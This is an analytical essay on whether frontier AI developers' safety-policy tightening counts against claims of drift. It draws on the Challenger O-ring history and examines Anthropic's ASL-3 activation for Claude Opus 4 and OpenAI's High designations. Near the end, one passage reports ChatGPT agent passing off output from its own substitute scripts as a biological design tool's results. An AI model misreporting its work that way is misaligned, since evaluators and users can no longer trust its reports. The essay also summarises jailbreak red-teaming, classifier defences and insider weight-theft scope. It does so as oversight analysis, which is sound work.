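# When AI developers tighten their safety standards, and how far that counts against claims of drift

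## What the drift claim says and what would count against it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, most of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out what protections a model needs if it has certain dangerous abilities. The companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. Critics say the standards behind the policies are slipping, gradually and mostly unnoticed, as organizations do before disasters. This is usually called drift.

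The companies can answer that between May 2025 and November 2026 several of them put stricter protections on a model before they had established that it needed them, kept models from the public, or paused training. In the same period they also loosened some of their rules. How much the stricter decisions count against drift depends on how a drifting organization looks from outside, particularly whether it ever tightens its standards. The best-documented case of drift, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, suggests that it does.

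### The Challenger joint

Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a joint in its right booster rocket failed. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch these rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, the gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Over the next four years, as the damage recurred, both organizations raised the amount they considered acceptable.

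They did this with calculations. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that the gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA ruled, based on that margin of about five percent, that erosion was no obstacle to launch. Reviewers could then accept new damage if it fell within the range of earlier damage. In January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, hot gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between the segments. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, called this a kind of Russian roulette, in which people lower their standards "because we got away with it last time".

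The sociologist Diane Vaughan named the process normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept, step by step, what its own rules once treated as a warning. People often take the phrase to mean that staff ignore the rules, and Vaughan began with a similar idea. She was looking for misconduct, which she defined as requiring rule violations, and chose the three most controversial apparent violations in the Commission's report to study in depth. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her describing how she discovered that they were not what she had thought. On Vaughan's account, an AI developer could not clear itself of drift by proving that it had followed its framework to the letter, because the reading of the rules can change while everyone complies with them.

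The term has already been applied to AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison passes on an argument by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about companies that let the output of language models trigger consequential actions. Rehberger argues that the output is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence it, but most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the companies drop human checks. He is criticizing the trust that vendors place in model output. Critics of the developers' safety frameworks make a different charge but describe the same mechanism. They argue that no catastrophe has happened yet, and that each uneventful release makes the next one easier to approve.

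### Tightening inside a drifting organization

NASA tightened its safety assessment of the O-rings more than once. In December 1982 its Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, accepted test results showing that the second ring could stop sealing the joint as pressure rose, and changed the joint's classification from having a backup to having none. NASA required a backup, but headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Presidential Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied any connection. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

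The clearer example dates from the summer of 1985. In June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a flight that had launched in April. The first ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the gas had also damaged the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint. By Marshall's definition, the problem therefore blocked every launch until staff had resolved it or had sufficient grounds to conclude that it would not recur on the next flight. The record of the constraint, which the Presidential Commission reviewed at a hearing, is dated 10 July 1985 and lists six flights.

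Mulloy waived the constraint for all six. He told the Presidential Commission that he took a constraint to mean a duty to address the problem at each pre-flight review, where his team would check whether the latest damage lay within their experience. The constraint also did not cover the joints between the booster's segments, the kind that destroyed Challenger, although the commissioner Sally Ride pointed out that a failed damage model for the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the model for the other joints too. The Commission established that the two senior managers above Mulloy in the chain that approved Challenger's launch had heard of neither the constraint nor the waivers, although NASA's reporting rules required Marshall to report such constraints up the chain.

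The remedy that came with the constraint was to raise the pressure of a preflight check, in which technicians forced gas into the joint to see whether the rings held. Marshall concluded that a check at 100 pounds per square inch could miss a ring that was not sealing, because the insulating putty in front of it held the pressure, and so doubled the pressure for the nozzle joints. This reasoning about the check was sound, but the gas also blew holes in the putty, which focused hot gas on the ring during ignition. The share of flights with nozzle-ring damage was 12 percent when the check ran at 50 pounds, 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA agreed that they had known higher pressure could add to the erosion.

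Investigators found the Challenger launch constraint because the shuttle exploded. Nobody has gone through the files of all the organizations that imposed a constraint and waived it without harm, or that imposed one and enforced it. So Challenger shows that drift and formal tightening can occur together, but not how often they do.

### Two models that expect it

For that one would want a theory of why organizations drift, and the two best-known ones both allow for occasional tightening. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement within three boundaries, beyond which lie economic failure, unbearable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push away from the economic boundary, and staff look for ways to save effort. People constantly try out small variations in how they work, and because these two pressures are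 steady, the variations add up to a migration towards the unsafe boundary. Rasmussen interpreted the accidents at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl this way. No single person need decide to take the risk. Where a system has several layers of defence, a breach in one has no visible effect, so nobody notices as the defences weaken.

In Rasmussen's account, safety campaigns can hold work back from the edge of safe operation, but only while somebody keeps them up, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops. He was also sceptical of simply adding margin, because people adapt and use it up; his examples include radar and anti-lock brakes. If the new arrangement also leaves less room to recover from a mistake, it can make things worse. Rasmussen recommended making the edge explicit and visible, and letting people learn to work near it. A published threshold for dangerous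 capabilities is a fair attempt to do this, so it counts in the developers' favour under drift theory. Its weakness is that the same company sets the threshold, measures its own distance from it and may move it.

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) described how organizations balance production against protection. Spending too much on protection bankrupts an organization, and spending too little leads to a catastrophe. According to Work Safety Hub's *beyond ordinary part 2 organisational accidents*, a practitioner's account of the model, the two compete in the short term, and production generally wins until an accident happens. Protection increases after an accident, but in the quiet period that follows, managers give up the new protection to raise output, until the next and perhaps worse accident. Protection therefore repeatedly rises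 and falls, and anyone who looks only at the increases will see an organization that keeps getting safer.

Rasmussen's and Reason's diagrams are sketches that organize what accident reports had in common, and neither shows how often a drifting organization tightens. Goh, Love and colleagues (2012) built a causal model of production against protection in *Organizational Accidents* because existing theories had not dealt adequately with the complexity of the relationship. Still, the two sketches differ usefully. In Reason's, an accident triggers the tightening, while Rasmussen's counter-pressure can come at any time and fades when people stop applying it. A tightening straight after an embarrassing incident therefore fits Reason's account of a drifting organization well, while one that comes before any incident fits it badly but could still be one of Rasmussen's campaigns.

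### How a safety framework works

Anthropic (2023) published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). By December 2025 twelve companies had published such frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve had set capability thresholds, and eight had stated conditions under which they would halt development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but lets them set the thresholds.

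Most frameworks have three steps. The developer first defines a threshold, a level of dangerous ability. It then tests whether each new model has reached that level, and it should try hard to draw out what the model can do, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer must have specified protections in place before going further. Some protections, such as filters that block help with weapons, guard against misuse by customers. Others guard the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them has the model without its filters.

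In the RSP as it stood in 2025, the threshold that will matter most is the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic then had to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a step up from its ASL-2 baseline. ASL-3 had a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard for the model's weights. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for deployment had four layers: checks on who gets access, classifiers that screen prompts and answers, slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for patching newly found ways around the filters. The security plans included requiring staff to get authorization from several people to reach the weights. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February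 2026.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework. Its second version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. OpenAI must have suitable security controls while developing a High model and safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is a clever choice, because otherwise OpenAI would compare each model with tools that included its previous one. The permitted danger could then rise with every release, much as accepted O-ring damage did once reviewers compared it only with earlier damage.

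Evaluation is the step most open to dispute, because tests often cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. A developer may then make a precautionary designation, treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold without having established that it has. Or it may decide that the model has not crossed the threshold because there is no proof that it has. A framework's text can permit both responses, so the text alone is not enough to distinguish a careful company from a drifting one.

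A small example from Anthropic's first year under the policy shows how hard such changes can be to interpret. The company checked its own compliance and published the lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety buffer that the policy mentioned. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months and noted that current methods did not allow confident predictions of the buffer. Anthropic said that rushed tests are worse tests and that the lapses had posed minimal risk. A critic can accurately say that Anthropic changed the rule to match its practice, and compare this to the O-ring pattern. A defender can accurately reply that NASA did not look for its own lapses and publish them.

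### Three different claims

Part of the trouble is that "their standards are slipping" can mean at least three things.

The drift claim can mean, in its plain sense, that standards fell: the company now demands less for a model of a given danger than it used to. A tightening that is real and lasts counts directly against this claim, but it has to be weighed against any loosening elsewhere. A company may strengthen its filters against bioweapons in the same month in which it relaxes another rule. Adding protections also isn't always a tightening, because frameworks require more of them as models become more dangerous. A company that applies ASL-3 protections to a model that has clearly crossed the ASL-3 threshold has kept its standard. It has raised its standard only if it acts earlier or does more than the rule requires.

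A claim of drift can also mean that standards rose, but more slowly than the hazard. The safety margin, the distance between the protections in place and those that the hazard calls for, then shrinks. On the shuttle, Thiokol's later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, which on paper made the margin over the predicted loss of 0.090 inches much wider than before. By then, a ring on an actual flight had lost 0.171 inches. If this version of the claim is right, developers will keep tightening their standards, so examples of tightening count very little against it. To answer it, a developer would have to show that its protections have grown at least as fast as its models' capabilities, which a list of stricter measures does not show, however long it is.

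Some critics mean that standards were too low from the beginning. Strictly, this is not a claim of drift, because it can be true even if nothing has changed. A tightening is hardly evidence against it and may even support it a little, since a company that raises its standards concedes that they could have been higher. The shuttle shows that a case can involve both an early flaw and later drift. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported in October 1977, more than three years before the first flight, that leaving Thiokol's joint design unchanged was unacceptable. The Presidential Commission traced the accident to that faulty design as well as to the years of growing tolerance that followed.

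### Weighing a tightening

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten developers who hold their standards would announce a new safety review in a given year, and that eight in ten drifting ones would too. The ratio is 9 to 8, so an announcement barely changes the odds that a developer is steady rather than drifting. Now suppose that four in ten steady developers would at some point hold back a finished and profitable model, against one in ten drifting ones. The ratio is 4 to 1, so seeing a developer do this multiplies the odds that it is steady by four.

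An action that a careful company would take is weak evidence of care if a drifting company could take it just as easily. People often make the mistake of considering only what a careful company would do. A careful organization would have imposed the launch constraint of July 1985, but a drifting one could have done so just as easily, so the constraint was weak evidence. Nobody has measured how likely careful and drifting AI developers are to take such actions, so any figure will be a judgement, but five questions make the judgement less arbitrary. Each concerns a feature that drifting organizations find harder to produce than steady ones.

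- What triggered it? Reason's model has drifting organizations tighten after accidents, so a measure that follows a public failure carries a ratio close to one. A company that acts on an inconclusive test result, before any harm, deserves more credit. Mulloy imposed his constraint after a ring had burned through.

- Did a rule decide it, or somebody's discretion? When a rule written years earlier forces an unwelcome step, the framework has shown that it can bind. Discretion is harder to score. A company that goes beyond its rules displays more care than they require, but it also remains free not to do so next time, as Mulloy was free to lift what he had imposed. Anthropic has since April 2026 had a sentence in its policy confirming that it may pause development even where the policy does not demand it, which permits a great deal and promises nothing.

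- What did it cost? Both models treat drift as a response to economic pressure, so a measure that loses revenue, or time against a competitor, is one that a drifting company should be reluctant to take. The launch constraint delayed no flight.

- Could outsiders check it? Companies announce their stricter measures and have less reason to announce the others, so the public record will contain too many tightenings whichever hypothesis is true. Checks by people whom the company does not control help to correct for this. In the shuttle programme even the managers two levels up could not see the constraint.

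- Did it last? Rasmussen's counter-pressure fades and Reason's managers trade the protection away, so what happens in the following months says more than the announcement does. For decisions made in the autumn of 2026 it is simply too early to know. In the case of the O-rings, Thiokol asked in December 1985 to close the problem, at Marshall's request according to one of its engineers. On 23 January 1986 somebody at Marshall entered it in the tracking system as closed. Mulloy later testified that the entry was an error. Challenger launched five days after it.

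## Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had not used on any model before, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The ASL-3 designation was precautionary, because the company had not established that Opus 4 crossed the CBRN threshold. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the ASL-3 standard.

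### Why doubt was enough

Anthropic made this decision because its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". An inconclusive test therefore led to stricter protections, whereas the O-ring reviewers had let doubtful damage pass.

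The CBRN threshold is imprecise because Anthropic words it in two ways. The policy refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons, while Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, refers to help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. With "or", a model that only helped somebody get hold of a pathogen would cross the threshold, whereas with "and" it would also have to help with using the weapon. The tests that weighed most in the decision were about acquisition, so Opus 4 looks closer to the threshold under the "or" wording.

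Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to release under ASL-2. It had also seen some improvement on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and it expected its next models to approach or cross the threshold. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to apply the higher protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, so that it would be ready and could start finding faults in them. Anthropic had therefore largely made its decision before it finished testing Opus 4, and it found no reason in the test results to reverse it.

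### What the tests showed

Most of Anthropic's tests can show that a model lacks some ability needed to help somebody build a weapon, but they can't show that it could help. That generally requires trials with people, and Anthropic ran one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes giving groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

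The internet group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent, and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing each model group's score by the internet group's score. Uplift was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, compared with 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 under the same updated rubric. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

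Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side of Anthropic's own threshold, and the company still concluded that the result was too close to rule out ASL-3. This seems right, because the Opus 4 group's average was 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, and at 76 percent the uplift would have been just over 3. But a company looking for a reason to avoid the new protections could have cited the 2.53 uplift alone.

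The other results were mixed, as the main ones show:

| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning to acquire a weapon | up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more significant risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1, design and laboratory protocol | below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2, same design | below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.635 | 0.720 |
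| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts | more than 80 percent (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

Both new models did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, on the 33 weapons questions. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people graded it by hand. In another test, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Every model met one of these requirements, but none met both. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but that both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers. Several outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

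The case for leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 is weaker than the case for moving Opus 4 up. On both virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored above the level that would have ruled out danger, in a middle zone where Anthropic's own rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic commented that the model stayed below the level that would have confirmed danger, but its policy instead requires it to show that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic also had evidence of low uplift from a trial, and Deloitte found that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7. However, the trial participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic acknowledged this and planned more tests, which it did not expect to change the result.

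A few weeks later, two researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the biological tests of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). They concluded that none of the tests gave strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Models already beat the experts on the common question sets, and the written trials did not measure hands-on laboratory skill or access to equipment. Ho and Berg also could not make sense of some of Anthropic's thresholds. If the internet group scored 25 percent, a threshold of five times that would be 125 percent, and Anthropic had not published the rubric that might explain it.

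Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the same weak evidence could not rule out the danger. They counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found none from four of the eight companies. Their argument applies to any model as capable as Opus 4, so it raises the question of why other developers' models had lighter protections. OpenAI took a comparable step with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

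### Filters on what goes in and what comes out

Anthropic aimed the new deployment protections at untrained attackers using universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's protections across a wide range of questions. It expected that such an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and so would need a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard, almost anyone could find and use one.

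The main defence is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that monitor what the user sends and what Claude writes back in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. Anthropic wrote down which uses it prohibits, which are close to weapons work but may be legitimate, and which are plainly fine. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic was considering whether to widen their coverage.

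Several slower measures back up the classifiers. Other classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks, and they can use more computing power because nobody is waiting for an answer. A bug bounty pays between $1,500 and $26,000 to people who report a universal jailbreak. Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen customer credentials. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it generates variations of the attack and trains the classifiers on them, which it can often do within ten days. Customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would block can ask for an exemption, and Anthropic vets them by hand and monitors their use.

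The best evidence that the classifiers work comes from attempts to defeat earlier versions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight. They took an estimated 50 hours on average, and the fastest took 33. The answers they got usually had less detail than an unprotected model would have given, but participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they may have been able to get more.

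Anthropic also tested the classifiers it was about to release. They blocked 98.3 percent of a collection of successful attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1 percent for the version that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. The new classifiers also blocked 99.7 percent of 10,000 harmful biology prompts that testers had disguised in known ways. These results are good, but they cover only attacks that Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic also noted that the classifiers in the product might be easier to defeat than those in the public challenge, because they were smaller and set to block fewer innocent requests.

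Anthropic also tested a jailbreak from an expert tester. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day that Anthropic had added because of technical problems. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. With groups this small, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks are equally useless.

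The protections have drawbacks for ordinary users. In an experiment on adapting quickly to new attacks, retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but raised the share of innocent graduate-level biology questions that the classifiers wrongly blocked from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Those questions are far closer to the restricted subject than normal traffic, where Anthropic expected few errors. It called the additional computing required "moderate".

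Whether these protections satisfy the ASL-3 standard depends on how one reads it. The policy asks for protections that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic read this as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible, for instance one that also covered unlikely paths, but rejected it because it judged the burdens too great for the benefits. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on 10 to 20 percent of days or fewer. Protection was weaker against an attacker who needed only a little help. Anthropic's interpretation is reasonable, and the company deserves credit for publishing it. But Anthropic was interpreting a standard it had to meet itself, and Vaughan's account of Challenger is a reason to pay attention to such decisions.

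### Security for the weights

Anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the classifiers. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop attackers less capable than a determined state, such as criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, many of them standard at security-conscious companies. Any employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company computers run only software from an approved list.

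A less common control limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights of a large model take up so much space, a tight limit would make theft slow enough to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough over time. It also listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work, so some of the controls had gaps at launch. The standard anticipated that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2 percent.

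### The change of 14 May

Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed which insiders the standard had to guard against. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to its change log, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, a revision it called minor.

The new footnote defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the definition depends on access rather than skill. The standard still covers basic insiders, who have no such access. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to be highly protected against theft by the employees best placed to commit it.

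Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research objected publicly the day after the launch. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" are, so he did not know how many employees the exclusion covered, but he guessed that it could be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals usually break into a company by taking over an employee's account. Greenblatt doubted that a company could be highly protected against criminals with an employee's access if it need not withstand theft by that employee. He also thought that staff would find it harder to judge the company's security, because their easiest check is to ask how they would steal the weights themselves.

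Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It argued that theft of the weights accounts for little of the risk that amateurs will use a model to make CBRN weapons, and that theft is not what makes a model dangerous when it can do the work of a junior AI researcher, another threshold that triggers ASL-3 security. Greenblatt disagreed with both. He argued that thieves might want a valuable model for other reasons, and that it could then spread to people who would misuse it. He also argued that a model that speeds up AI research would be dangerous in the hands of a less careful developer. Finally, he pointed out that ASL-3 security has to be adequate for every model up to the ASL-4 threshold, not just Opus 4.

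His question about compliance is harder to answer. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic already met the old requirement when it reached that conclusion about Opus 4, it is unclear why it lowered the requirement just before the launch. Greenblatt took this as a sign that Anthropic might have been out of compliance until the change, but he also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. The policy allowed such measures if they reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Or Anthropic may have concluded only after 14 May that it could not rule out ASL-3. That would have been technically compliant, though Greenblatt thought it would be bad practice to delay the decision until the rule was easier.

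Nothing public shows which of these happened. The timing is suspicious but circumstantial, and Greenblatt did not think the lower security made Opus 4 very dangerous. He appreciated the new protections and the public log of changes, and thought other developers had worse safety policies. But the change does fit the drift claim in the plain sense that standards fell. The authorization rules for employees partly make up for the lower standard, since they apply to the people the footnote excludes. However, Anthropic can change those rules without amending its policy, so they are a weaker commitment than the one it gave up.

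### Two further disputes over the standard

Critics also accused Anthropic of breaking a promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic had made that commitment in its first policy, in September 2023. It was a sensible precaution, because a developer that writes a rule under pressure to release a model may write one that the model passes. Anthropic dropped the commitment in a later version of the policy, and it had not described the ASL-4 protections by the time it activated ASL-3.

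The reply was correct that the policy specified the ASL-4 thresholds. A March 2025 revision added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 for this ability and found it far below that level. But the policy did not yet set out the ASL-4 protections. It promised more information "in a future update" and committed Anthropic to describing them before it trained or deployed any model that reached the threshold. The critics were right that the new commitment was weaker, because Anthropic could now have an ASL-3 model on the market without knowing what protections an ASL-4 model would need.

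A later dispute was about the employees of other companies in whose data centres Anthropic runs some of its models. Some of these employees have access to the machines, and critics argued that ASL-3 security could be no better than the security of the data centres. The standard explicitly covers corporate espionage teams, and a data-centre provider may also be a competitor, so the critics thought Anthropic had committed itself to resisting theft by its own suppliers.

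Anthropic says the standard applies wherever its models run, and it requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including insider protections, audit logs and access approval. The new footnote explains the words "internal employees", but it does not make clear whether a provider's technicians count as insiders. If they do, the exclusion may cover many of them. Otherwise, Anthropic has to be highly protected against them, and it relies on the provider for much of that protection. Without an independent audit that covers the providers, people outside the companies cannot tell whether the controls would be enough.

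### What happened to the precaution

When it launched Opus 4, Anthropic said that it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them. It kept them, and released Claude Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 in August 2025. In September it also applied ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about four months after deciding that Sonnet 4 did not need it. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, so this does not show that Anthropic was wrong about Sonnet 4, but it does show that the company was applying the stricter standard more widely as its models improved.

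Anthropic seems to have moved on without establishing whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. The table of contents in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum* presents the biological tests mainly as ways to rule out ASL-4 and lists the ASL-3 tests as additional. For a later Claude model, Anthropic ran a virology trial at the ASL-4 level and tests with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Once a company has applied ASL-3 to all its strongest models, it has little reason to find out whether the first one needed it.

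According to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, a news account of Anthropic's complete rewrite of its safety policy in February 2026, the company counted the faster development of ASL-3 protections among the policy's successes. Anthropic also said it still had difficulty determining when a model crosses a threshold.

According to the same account, Anthropic developed increasingly sophisticated classifiers to meet the standard. That is the company's own assessment, and a better test would be its 2025 forecast that a highly effective jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in five to ten. A regular count of such days would show whether the forecast held, and would be more informative to outsiders than block rates on attacks that Anthropic had already collected.

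### The five questions

Anthropic activated ASL-3 because of an inconclusive test result, without an accident or scandal forcing it to, which is the kind of trigger that Reason's model of a drifting organization least predicts. The security change is harder to view favorably. Nobody outside the company knows what prompted it, and the approaching release is the most obvious explanation.

A written rule largely explains why Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4. The May revision changed only a footnote, so the policy already required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous when its safety was in doubt. The activation was therefore mostly a case of a company keeping its standard under uncertainty, and only the early preparation went beyond what the rule required. Anthropic's discretion mattered more in clearing Sonnet 4 and in deciding what "robust" means, and it chose the less demanding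 option both times.

The protections required engineering work and computing power, and they annoyed some biologists. They do not appear to have delayed the release, because Anthropic had built them in advance and launched Opus 4 on the day it announced them. Anthropic therefore gave up less than it would have by withholding a model. But a drifting company would have been less likely to spend money on protections before it needed them, so the preparation is some evidence against drift.

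Outsiders could check part of this. Deloitte graded the main trial, external specialists tested the model, and Anthropic published enough about its evaluations for Ho and Berg to criticize them, though they still had to take many of the results on trust. On the security of the model weights, Anthropic cited outside audits of its early security design and several certifications, but these don't let a reader check whether it met the old insider requirement on 13 May.

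The deployment protections have stayed in place and now cover more models. On its own, that half of the decision is fairly good evidence against drift, since a steady company is perhaps a few times likelier than a drifting one to act this way. The security half is much weaker evidence, because a drifting company could also have added a hundred controls while lowering the standard they had to meet.

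## OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability, 2025 and 2026

Eight weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI made a similar decision. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and complete tasks for the user, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. On 5 February 2026 it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity. Both designations were precautionary. A higher label raises the standard only if the company then meets its framework's requirements for that level, and a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had not done so for GPT-5.3-Codex.

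### Notice in June

A month before the first designation, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach High. It said that waiting for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards was unacceptable, and it promised not to release a High model until it was confident it had sufficiently mitigated the risks. That could mean delaying a release, limiting who could use the model or turning off features. OpenAI had already added early versions of the safeguards to models below the threshold, including o3, the reasoning model it launched in April.

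The biology threshold concerns help for novices, whom OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as people with a basic relevant technical background. A model that crosses the threshold needs security controls and safeguards against misuse.

The framework does not specify what OpenAI should do when the tests are inconclusive, whereas Anthropic's policy required Anthropic to treat such a model as having crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence. It may find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. OpenAI could therefore probably have released ChatGPT agent without designating it High and still followed its own rules.

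### A small step from o3

OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results support this. For most tests, OpenAI used a version of the agent trained not to refuse. This version did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions, although all of them, even the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40 percent.

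In another test, models had to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol and explain how to fix it. The agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model in the comparison, but lower than the 42 percent median of 19 scientists with doctorates. OpenAI had reported 43 percent for o3 in April, but lowered the figure after further work to exclude answers that the model could have looked up online. On questions about practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, every model beat the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates, but none reached the experts' consensus score.

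SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, found larger differences. Eight of its staff tested the unprotected agent, which performed about as well as o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of this kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to an attacker. The agent was also unreliable. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. During two of the tests, the product seemed to change. The agent began answering after a single short step of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's.

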